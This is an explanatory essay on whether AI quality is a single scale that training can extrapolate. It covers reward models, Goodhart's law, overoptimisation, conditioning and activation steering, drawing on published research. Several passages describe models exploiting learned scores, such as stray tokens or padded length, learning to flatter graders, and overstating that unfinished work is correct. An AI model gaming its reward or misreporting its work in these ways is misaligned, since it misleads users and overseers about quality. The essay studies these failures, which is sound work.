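# Is Goodness a Single Scale That AI Models Can Be Pushed Further Along?

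## What it would mean for goodness to be a scale

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn in two stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing. Developers then have people or other models grade responses, or pick the better of two, and train the model to produce more responses of the preferred kind. These judgements can only cover responses that already exist. Some researchers still hope that a model can learn from them the direction in which responses get better, and go further in that direction than the best example it saw. For that to work, goodness has to be something like a scale, and the model has to have learned exactly that scale.

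Suppose a model is trained on thousands of answers, each preceded by a grade from 1 to 7, and learns what sort of answer follows each grade. If a user then types a 9, the model might write an answer better than any it trained on. It might also treat the 9 as another 7, or exaggerate whatever set the 7s apart from the 6s, which could be insight or the number of paragraphs.

Existing practice comes close to this case. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compares InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with older models by having people rate their outputs from 1 to 7. *HelpSteer*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), uses grades in training itself. About 200 annotators graded 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One model learned to predict these grades, then graded a second collection of conversations. A larger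 model then learned to write responses that matched the grades in its input. At test time the researchers set all five grades to 4, although their annotators had given responses an average of only 2.79 for helpfulness.

A 4 was still the top of their scale, so the request stayed inside the training range, the span of quality and other features that the training examples cover. Asking for a 9 when the grades stop at 7 is extrapolation, which means applying a learned relation outside that range. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective does not constrain what a model does with such a request. The result can still be good. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes a model that learned from recorded games, each marked with the score the player went on to achieve. On some Atari games, including Seaquest, the researchers could prompt it with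 a higher score than any in the records, and they concluded that it is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". Anyone can check the result of a game by its score, but someone has to judge whether an essay or a piece of advice deserves a 9.

### How comparisons become a score

People find it much easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to grade responses consistently, so developers mostly collect comparisons. They use these to train a reward model, which gives each response a quality score, a single number for how good it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

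The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices people make. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 5 and B scores 4. The exponent in the formula is then −1, which gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The chance is 88% if the gap is 2, and 50% if the scores are equal. Training works backward from people's choices to the scores. For each pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. With scores of 5 and 4, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over many pairs as small as possible.

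The formula uses only the gap between scores. Scores of 105 and 104 give the same 73%, so a score means nothing on its own. If the grades are Bradley-Terry scores, the request for a 9 is exactly a request for a response that people would prefer to a 7 as often as they prefer a 7 to a 5, which is 88% of the time. The formula doesn't show whether such a response exists.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if some score can reproduce people's preferences, the best fit recovers those preferences for the pairs that occur in the data. This guarantee doesn't cover a response better than every training example, because such a response appears in none of those pairs. The reward model will still score it, but the score will depend on how the network happens to generalise.

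The same paper derives what the score measures in a simple case, where the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two sources. There, a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the winners to its probability among the losers. So a feature that is common among winners and rare among losers tends to raise the score, whether or not it made them win.

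This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for true quality, which is how good a response is by the standard the score's makers had in mind. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so in experiments researchers replace it with something they can compute, such as a game score or the output of a larger reward model.

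### Three claims that travel together

Talk of pushing a model "further along" usually contains three claims:

- Good responses differ from bad ones along one dimension.
- That dimension continues past the best training example.
- What the model learned is quality, and not something that accompanies quality in the training data.

The claim that goodness has one dimension requires only that a single number can rank responses by how good they are, however complicated the computation of that number is. Each of these claims can be true while another is false.

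A scale can have a maximum. A teacher might grade worksheets of seven sums by the number of correct answers, which is exactly what the teacher cares about. That number orders the worksheets perfectly, but nobody can improve on seven correct answers, so a model that tries to produce a worksheet that scores 9 will fail.

A scale can also keep going up without measuring quality. Suppose graders favoured longer answers because those tended to contain more of what they needed, and the model learned to treat length as the scale. It could then meet a request for a 9 simply by writing more. Wang and colleagues collected separate grades partly to keep models from learning to favour length over substance. Labellers may also reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, a risk that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions. In games of chance, a high score may reflect only luck. A model trained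 on gamblers' records and asked for the largest winnings might well choose the long shot over the sensible bet. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites earlier findings that requests for very high returns can "count on luck".

Finally, judgements can be entirely about quality and still not fit on a single scale. Suppose three explanations of a theorem rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on depth. Three graders each care about a different one of these qualities. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases the fitted reward model expresses the closest set of preferences that scores can represent, with more weight on pairs that people compared more often. If every pair is equally common here, the model gives all three explanations the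 same score, so it learns nothing from three reasonable views about quality. It predicts 50% for every pair, where the true figure is 67%.

A single score at the end of training is not evidence that goodness has a single dimension, because a Bradley-Terry reward model outputs one number only because its designers gave it one output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real preferences often break the model's assumptions, which include that preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and that one number determines them.

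Separate grades are more informative. In the data of Wang and colleagues, helpfulness correlates strongly with correctness (0.85) and fairly strongly with coherence (0.63), but only weakly with verbosity (0.26) and complexity (0.24), the grade for intellectual depth. A correlation of 1 would mean that two grades rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation. These figures cover only the range of responses given by one 43-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the correlations could be quite different among much better answers.

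### Ways of pushing further

Developers have at least five ways to ask a model for more than its ordinary output.

- Conditioning means telling a model, by a tag or a prompt, what level of quality to produce. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) writes the score into the prompt as a number, so a user can type one that no example carried, whereas *Quark* (2022) sorts examples into bands with a special token for each and has no token above the top band.
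- Best-of-n means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest quality score. The model itself stays as it was, and the winner is always something it could already have written.
- Reinforcement learning changes the model, making responses with high scores more probable. It repeats this over many rounds, so it can arrive at responses that the original model would almost never have produced.
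- Extrapolating weights starts from the numbers inside the network that training sets, and takes the difference between their values before and after training on quality. Developers then add more than the whole of that difference to the original model, as if the training had gone on in a straight line.
- Steering activations leaves the weights alone and alters the temporary values that the network computes while it writes, a technique that *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations* (2024) traces to work by Turner and colleagues in 2023. Researchers look for a direction in those values that corresponds to a trait, then add a multiple of it at each step.

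Best-of-n and reinforcement learning search for high scores, so they also find responses that the score overrates. *Decision Transformer* conjectures that this is why conditioning needs fewer safeguards, since a model that only imitates examples with a given label does not search for errors in a learned score. But the theory behind conditioning requires the training data to contain examples that reached the high score, according to *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023), and a request for a 9 has no such examples.

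To limit the search, developers usually add a penalty to reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty (*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, 2025). KL divergence measures how far a model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over responses the new model writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. If a model drops half of its original output (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion, each remaining response becomes twice as probable, so the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Researchers use KL divergence to gauge optimisation pressure.

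Too much pressure leads to overoptimisation, in which the score rises while true quality falls. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), for example, models that trained on their own verdicts began to insert stray non-English tokens into their stories. Steering can go wrong in a similar way. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that aggressive steering made one model, LLaDA, repeat itself, and that the repetitive text got misleadingly good results on perplexity, a standard automatic measure of fluency.

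### Work that people cannot grade

None of this is very pressing as long as people can tell a 7 from a 9, because they can try a method, read the results and keep what works. It becomes a problem when models do work that their supervisors can't judge. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns on its Alignment Science Blog that standard training might teach such models to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. A commenter on the forum post *Weak to strong generalization* goes further, saying that people know roughly what outcomes they want but can't choose between two courses of action they don't understand. They would press one button or the other "effectively at random", and a reward model can't learn anything about quality from such choices.

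If a scale learned from work people can grade continued upward, it could be used to improve models beyond the point where people can grade them. Some of that improvement may be easy. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) notes that people's answers vary a great deal, so a model that averages out the variation can beat the individuals it learned from. But averaging only removes mistakes people make by a standard they already hold. It doesn't help much where the standard itself is in question, as in ethics, where nobody can define a superhuman answer the way the rules of chess define a win.

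People take three positions on this. The most hopeful is that pretrained models already have a coherent concept of quality that extends above anything people have graded. *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* tries to bring out this concept by searching, without human labels, for judgements that fit together as one concept. The opposing position is that many things track goodness for a while and then diverge from it, so the highest values of any learned score stop matching true quality. If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* takes this position about superintelligent systems. The third position is that quality has several parts, and some of them, such as correct spelling, reach a ceiling while others, such as depth of insight, have no known limit.

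## The case that models hold a notion of quality that extends upward

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that a model trained to predict the next piece of text might surpass human performance. Patel had suggested that such a model could perhaps only match it. Sutskever answered that if the model is smart enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he thought there was a pretty good chance that the model could extrapolate how they would behave.

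When Patel asked where the model would get that insight, Sutskever replied that it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that to predict very well what people write, a model has to learn what makes them write it, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. It can then work out what a person would do if they had a combination of these characteristics that nobody in the data has. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

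A model trained on the case notes of thousands of doctors could learn that careful doctors catch dangerous drug combinations, well-read ones recognise rare diseases, and good listeners pick up symptoms that patients mention only in passing. It could then predict what a doctor with all three traits would write, even if no doctor in the data had all three. The prediction is useful as long as each trait still has the same effect when combined with the others.

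This is conditioning, like the request for a 9, but a request in words gives the model much more to go on than a number that no training example had. "Insight" and "wisdom" appear throughout ordinary text, along with examples, arguments about what they mean and accounts of what happened to people who lacked them.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* splits the general claim into mechanisms that researchers can examine one at a time. The simplest is averaging out people's individual errors, and pooling their knowledge is almost as simple. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to each question will answer like a hydrologist on water and like an entomologist on bugs, which no single person can do. If experts wrote just as much about everything else, the model would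 learn a blend of expert and inexpert answers, and would do worse than each expert on that expert's own subject.

Cunningham also distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman." A model might make smaller errors than the average person, a crowd's averaged answer, or the best single person. Averaging and pooling can achieve all three. A much harder standard is to beat whoever is best at each question. This is the standard that matters for a request for a 9, and Cunningham argues that meeting it requires some form of extrapolation or using knowledge that people can't put into words.

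His mathematical model shows how extrapolation could work. It treats the answer to a question as a weighted sum of features, each of which is either +1 or −1. The same sum can stand for the quality of an essay:

quality = w₁ + w₂ × jargon + w₃ × padding

Here jargon is +1 if the essay is full of it and −1 if not, and padding is scored the same way. Let the essay's true value be 10 − 3 × jargon − 2 × padding. One teacher has seen a version with both faults, worth 5, and one without the jargon, worth 11. This teacher can work out the weight of jargon but not of padding. Another teacher has seen the version with both faults and one without the padding, worth 9, and can work out only the weight of padding. A model that learns from both teachers' records can find all the weights, and it correctly predicts that a version with neither fault is worth 15, although the best one in its data was worth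 11.

Cunningham calls this interpolation because the new essay only combines features that the data already covers, though its quality is above the training range. The prediction depends on the assumption that the gains from the two improvements can be added together. If 12 were the highest possible mark, or if readers needed some of the padding once the jargon had gone, the model would still predict 15, and no one could detect the mistake from the teachers' records.

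A model might also learn patterns that people have missed. Cunningham imagines one trained on astronomical observations that has picked up a cycle no astronomer knows about. He points out that its answer would then depend on the wording of the prompt. The model should answer as an astronomer would if asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but should give the true position if asked to complete "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". This complicates Sutskever's argument. Asking what a very wise person would advise looks more like the first prompt, because most text about exceptionally wise people was written by people who are not exceptionally wise. The model may have the information for a better answer and still give the advice an ordinary author would imagine a wise person giving.

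The last mechanism uses tacit knowledge. People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, so a model that learns from their ratings can search for the work they would rate highest. Cunningham cites a model trained on human ratings whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, but he cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters rewarded. *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, a short note looking ahead to progress in 2023, generalises from results like this. It argues that models mostly fall short of superhuman performance because nobody has optimised them directly for things like being funny, and it forecasts that a nearly human-level model with a learned measure of "better" will soon overtake people. However, this mechanism can improve a model's work only as far as people can recognise the improvement.

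Cunningham found little evidence of superhuman performance through imitation when he wrote in 2023, and later experiments have supported some of his mechanisms much more than others. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess transcripts and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. It did so when they lowered the temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable continuation. At a low temperature, the model nearly always plays its most probable move. This works like a majority vote among the players it learned from, which cancels out blunders as long as different players make different ones.

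Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly compared three routes in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented facts about fictional people and places so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about these facts.

- To test averaging, they gave each of 100 experts the right answer to only 20% of the facts. The trained model got more than 80% right at the lowest temperature. At a temperature of 1 it stayed close to the experts' own level.
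- To test pooling, they used experts who knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model was right almost every time.
- To test combination, they asked questions that required two linked facts which no single expert knew together. The model knew nearly all the single facts, yet it answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Guessing from which names and relations tend to occur together would get 20%.

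Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised the last figure to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into pooling, because each step was known to some expert. They used small models, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with a billion parameters. Current models may well do better, although their preliminary tests suggested that size alone would help only a little. They also say that their framework does not cover discovering skills that none of the experts had. So there is much better evidence for the routes that bring a model up to the top of the human range than for those that would take it higher.

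### Why a few labels might be enough

On the hopeful view, a model can learn such a broad standard from a limited set of judgements because it already learned the standard during pretraining. Pretraining text contains work of every quality, from school essays to classics, and an enormous number of judgements about it in book reviews, editors' corrections, bug reports and arguments under blog posts. A model can't predict a review well without some estimate of how good the book is. By the end of pretraining, it should therefore have a concept of quality based on the judgements of millions of people.

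On this account, fine-tuning only has to select a concept the model already has. If pretraining left a thousand equally plausible ideas of what the developers might want, and each comparison ruled out half the remaining ideas, ten comparisons would be enough to find the right one. The selected concept would also apply beyond the labelled examples. Grades on a few dozen school essays could pick out a scale that already covers the best essays ever written, and perhaps continues a little above them. Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, rests on a similar hope.

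The weak point in this case is that labels can't distinguish between two concepts that agree on every labelled example. Pretraining text contains the concept of a good essay, but also that of an essay a tired grader will like. If the graders were tired, the second concept fits their grades better.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this account. Since a reward model starts out as a language model, it could inherit a standard from pretraining. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every entry in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had built two reward models from the same preference data. The one that started from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one that started from Meta's Llama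 gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

Ten leading reward models showed the same general split. The ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five words about relationships and none about personal achievement or independence. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or independence. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave these words, before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, the difference proved "surprisingly durable".

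This is good evidence that preference training works with values models already have. But it is a problem for the hopeful view, because pretraining gave Gemma and Llama different standards. The two families rank different answers highest, so pushing each further along its own scale would lead to different places. When Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size, so larger models were not converging.

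Other work finds more agreement. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and measured how similar each pair was in the internal activity of Olmo and Qwen models, using two sizes of each and two training methods. Values that were similar in one model tended to be similar in the others, with an average correlation of 0.84. Models can share this structure and still rank the values differently, so the finding is compatible with the split between Gemma and Llama. The shared structure might help explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

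### A wellbeing scale inside an embedding model

If pretraining supplies a concept of what is good, researchers should be able to find it in a model that nobody has trained on moral judgements. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) used a list of actions such as helping, stealing and killing to find a direction in the language model BERT that served as a moral score. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) tried a harder version of the test on a more capable model.

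The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of 1,536 numbers. Their scenarios came from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements by crowdworkers. In one pair, somebody buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. The task is to say which scenario is more pleasant. The researchers first applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of items differs most, without using any labels. They then used the labels to learn which end of that direction was the pleasant one and where to set the cutoff.

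This single direction ordered 73.7% of new pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. BERT-large, an older model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the full training set of about 14,000 pairs, reached 74.6%. A direction from pretraining thus did nearly as well as fine-tuning on thousands of labels, as the argument from pretraining predicts.

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* that the creators of the data chose the scenarios to isolate pleasantness. When pleasantness is the main thing that varies in a set of sentences, the direction of greatest variation is likely to track it. In a set of ordinary web pages, that direction might well track topic or language instead. The result shows that the embedding contains an ordering by pleasantness, but not that this ordering is especially prominent in the model.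 The ordering is also incomplete, since using 300 directions instead of one raised the accuracy of the best set-up to 81.8%.

The test provides little evidence about extremes. Crowdworkers judged everyday events from the point of view of a typical person in the United States, and the dataset excluded scenarios on which they substantially disagreed. The far end of a direction that ranks soft bristles above sore gums could be a description of a flourishing life or a paragraph crammed with words like "soft" and "delicious". An accuracy of 73.7% on pairs from the middle of the range is consistent with either.

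### Signs of a general scale in newer models

Work from 2026 has looked for scales closer to the quality of a response, with mixed results. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states as it read two replies to the same request. The classifier picked the reply that people preferred in about 61% of new pairs, and a more flexible classifier did so in about 65%. Preference could be read from the internal states, but only weakly. This task is harder than telling soft bristles from painful ones, because both replies are plausible.

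In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a stronger signal for something slightly different. They wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for editing a paragraph, such as "include a dash", and the user scores each attempt +1 or −1. They fed these to Qwen3-8B, an open model, and compared its internal activity just before and just after a successful edit. The difference gave them a direction in the model's activity that was also informative on quite different tasks. Activity along this direction was higher for correct code than for buggy code, and it dropped just before the model backtracked on a mathematics problem.

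A general gauge of whether things are going well is close to what the hopeful view requires. But this gauge measures the model's confidence, which can differ from the quality of its work. When Jiang and colleagues increased activity along the direction, the model corrected itself less often and was more likely to say that an unfinished solution would turn out right. They also trained versions of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word then scored highest among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. Using this word in variable names doesn't improve code, but when told to do so, the models explained their code less, as if they had become surer of it.

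### Whether training favours acting smart over acting well

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their training data, which is one reason a model that acts smart in training usually acts smart elsewhere. Sceptics accept this for ability but doubt that it applies to goodness. Almost any task, even a badly designed one, rewards a model for being smart, and a smart model can keep correcting its mistakes by seeing what happens. If its program crashes, it can look for the bug. It has no comparable way to correct its values. If graders sometimes reward flattery, the simplest rule that fits their grades includes flattery, and a model that has come to value flattery won't see this as a mistake, because it can only judge its values by the values it already has.

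Those who hold the hopeful view can reply that knowing what people consider good is part of being smart. Human verdicts are facts about the world, and pretraining penalises a model for predicting them badly, just as it does for predicting chess moves badly. The same training that makes a model able therefore also teaches it human standards. This seems right about what a model can recognise, but the flattery example is about what later training leads it to do. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that recognising what is good and acting on it are separate. Berg and Kaiser altered models' internal states along a scale from bad to good and checked whether the models' later choices followed. In a base model, which had only been through pretraining, the choices hardly depended on the hidden state. The link emerged during preference training,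 the stage at which graders' mistakes enter the process.

The reply is also more convincing for some kinds of quality than for others. A proof or a program can fail in ways that anybody can detect, so a model can keep refining its sense of a good proof past the level of the people it learned from. Advice and ethics offer fewer such checks. Cunningham notes that where human judgement defines the right answer, as with the meaning of a sentence, no machine can be superhuman in the most demanding sense. A model that gets better at predicting people's moral verdicts will also reproduce the mistakes they share. The best response for the hopeful view is that text records people changing their minds after hearing more, so a model could learn which way verdicts move on reflection and continue in that direction, though none of the experiments described here tests this.

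Sutskever has become more worried about generalisation. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practises for 100. He suggested that the difficulty of teaching models human values reliably may be an instance of the same weakness. Patel asked whether pretraining might already give a model a value function, an internal sense of how well it is doing. Sutskever said it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious".

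These remarks are consistent with his 2023 argument, which applied only to a model that is smart enough, but they make it less clear that the models of 2025 met that condition. He described models that pass very hard tests but, when a user points out a bug, fix it by introducing a second one, then fix the second by bringing back the first. A model like that may imitate wise people well where it has many examples and poorly where it has few, and it has no examples of someone wiser than everyone in its data.

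## The case that the top of a learned score parts from quality

Sceptics usually start from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A hospital that wants better survival figures, for example, can get them by turning away its sickest patients. The law doesn't explain why measures fail, and some kinds of failure are much worse than others for anyone asking a model for a 9. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds. In two, somebody interferes with the measure or tries to exploit it. The other two, extremal and regressional Goodhart, require only that somebody selects for high scores, so they threaten any learned score.

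In extremal Goodhart, a proxy tracks true quality among ordinary responses, but selecting for very high scores leads to a different kind of response, for which the proxy no longer tracks quality. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy tracks quality everywhere, but with noise, so the highest scores are partly due to luck.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good, but less good than their height suggests, because other things matter too. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, is an example of the extremal kind. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk, so a coach who had studied only ordinary tall players would have badly overrated him.

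### Luck among the highest scores

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart treats the score X as true quality V plus an error E. Suppose that V and E are independent, that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero, and that their variances are σV² and σE². Then

E[V|X] = X × σV² / (σV² + σE²)

The left side is the average true quality of responses that score X. The fraction on the right is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so responses that score 4 have an average quality of 2, and those that score 10 average 5. If the standard deviation of the error is twice that of quality, the fraction is one fifth, and responses that score 10 average only 2.

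The score overstates the quality of every response above the average, and the overstatement grows as the score rises. But a higher score always means higher expected quality, however large the error is. In best-of-n sampling, if quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 and have a true quality of about 1.8. The highest-scoring of 10,000 will score about 5.4 and have a true quality of about 2.7.

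Noise of this kind therefore can't make things worse on its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the same formula to interpret their experiments, in which true quality rose and then fell as they pushed a learned score higher. They conclude that their reward models must have had some other kind of noise or Goodhart problem.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can shrink them to compensate. Shrinking the scores corrects the forecast of quality, but it changes which response is chosen only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose response A scores 6 and only a quarter of the variation in scores like A's comes from quality, while response B scores 4 and three quarters does. A is worth 1.5 on average and B is worth 3, so someone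 who goes by the raw scores will choose the wrong one. This could easily happen when developers push a model past its training range, because a reward model has less evidence for scoring responses unlike any in its training data.

### Errors large enough to swamp quality

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. About one in a billion is at least six standard deviations above the average. Other errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Personal fortunes and financial returns are distributed this way.

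Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can erase the gain in quality from selecting high-scoring responses. They assume that the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the required score rises without limit, the average quality of the responses that reach it falls back to the average of all responses. Suppose that one response in 10,000 triggers a fault in the reward model, which adds a random bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points, and that all other scores are exact. The top-scoring response out of 100 will nearly always be a good one. But a batch of a million will contain about 100 faulty scores, so the top-scoring response will be the one with the largest bonus, and its quality will be about average.

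The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, may not help. Suppose one in a million of the original model's responses gets a score of 1,000 because of an error. A new model could write such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 10, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.08. A model that drops half of its output has a KL divergence of 0.69. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, there is a model with an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

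They also prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises quality without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post, says "you can go full speed ahead" when errors are light-tailed.

To find out which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues had the language model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring text found only strings that Llama was extremely unlikely to write. A model that wrote the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and would score less than 0.03 higher on average. This is some evidence that the errors are light-tailed too, though the researchers tested only two reward models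 and could not search all possible text.

Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on quality, as Kwa and colleagues think it does in practice. In an example adapted from theirs, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for responses whose quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the middling rest it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A response that scores 2 then has an expected quality of about 0.9, while one that scores 4 has an expected quality of only about 0.3, because responses with a quality of 4 are so rare that nearly every score of 4 belongs to a middling response with a large error. So a higher score can mean lower expected quality even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

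Whether pushing a score higher improves quality depends partly on how the score's error relates to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if the two are jointly normal and quality varies more, expected quality keeps rising with the score even when quality and error are correlated. They also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst responses, and the expected quality of the top scorers falls to the lowest possible value. A sceptic who argues that pushing an imperfect score higher will do harm therefore has to make some claim about its errors.

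### A curve that looks straight

Extremal Goodhart can happen without noise. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can arise. In the first, a change of regime, the true relation is different at the extremes. Wind speed, for example, varies with height one way near the ground and another way above a certain boundary in the atmosphere. In the second, a single relation holds everywhere, but the learned version of it is too simple.

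Response length can illustrate the second. Suppose the true quality of an answer of L words is

quality = L/100 − L²/100,000

The first term is what the extra words contribute, and the second is how much of the reader's time and patience they take. A model fits a straight line to perfectly accurate grades for answers of 100 words (0.9) and 300 words (2.1). The line rises by 0.6 for every 100 words.

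| Words | True quality | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 700 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

Between 100 and 300 words, the line predicts an answer's quality to within 0.1. At 1,000 words it predicts 6.3, but the true quality is 0. True quality peaks at 2.5, at 500 words, so no answer has a quality of 6. A model that uses the line to aim for a 6 will write nearly 1,000 words.

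Asking more graders about the same two lengths wouldn't help, because the original grades were correct. A second model that fit a line to the same data would make the same mistake, so agreement between the two wouldn't show that either was right. In regressional Goodhart, by contrast, a second score with independent errors would reveal that a response had scored high by luck.

Gao and colleagues suggest that extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline they measured, and they illustrate this with answer length. They add that overlong answers from optimised models are a real problem they have seen in other experiments.

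The best reply to this example is that the model fitted the wrong line. If its training data had also included accurate grades for 200-word answers, it could have fitted a curve with one bend and correctly put the peak at exactly 500 words, even with no examples longer than 300. The example proves that a learned score can diverge from quality, but where it diverges depends on how well the model has learned how length relates to quality.

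Real grades are noisy, and the bend changes the grade at 200 words by only 0.1. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting the bend at twice its standard error would take about 150 grades at each of the three lengths. That is feasible for one feature, but a response has many features, and they can interact, so a reward model is likely to miss bends that are slight within the training range and steep outside it. A change of regime is even harder to learn, because the training data may contain no trace of it.

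### Turning up ethical expertise

Length is at least easy to measure. Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, considered the much more ambitious goal of getting better ethical answers from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, than its training data contained. One idea he discussed was to fine-tune the model on the writing of people who think carefully about ethics. The difference between the model before and after would serve as an "ethical expertise" vector, which developers could then turn up.

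Steiner's first objection is that expert writing differs from ordinary writing in many ways. It may be longer, more formal and more hesitant, as well as wiser, and the vector includes all of these differences. If ordinary advice contains one caveat and expert advice contains three, adding the vector once gives three caveats and adding it five times gives eleven, assuming the effect is proportional. Steiner says that isolating ethics would require a parallel internet full of highly ethical people, collected in the same way as the original.

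As a partial remedy, he suggests that developers could sample text from GPT-3 itself and have a classifier reject some of the less ethical samples, so that the two sets of text differ mainly in their ethics. This should remove many accidental differences. However, the classifier would have learned what counts as ethical from the same experts, so it might treat their formality as a sign of wisdom. Developers could go further and collect pairs of answers that match in length, tone and topic but differ in judgement. Each such improvement arguably lets them push further along the vector before the accidental differences dominate. The objection still applies to any differences they fail to match, because a strong enough push makes even a small difference large.

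Steiner's second objection concerns skills. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to carry the 1 when it adds numbers, so that it correctly answers 42 to 27 + 15. Amplifying that change can't improve a correct answer, and Steiner says the model would learn to "carry the 1 twice" and answer 52. A skill like this consists of precise steps that have to fit together, so doing more of one step breaks it.

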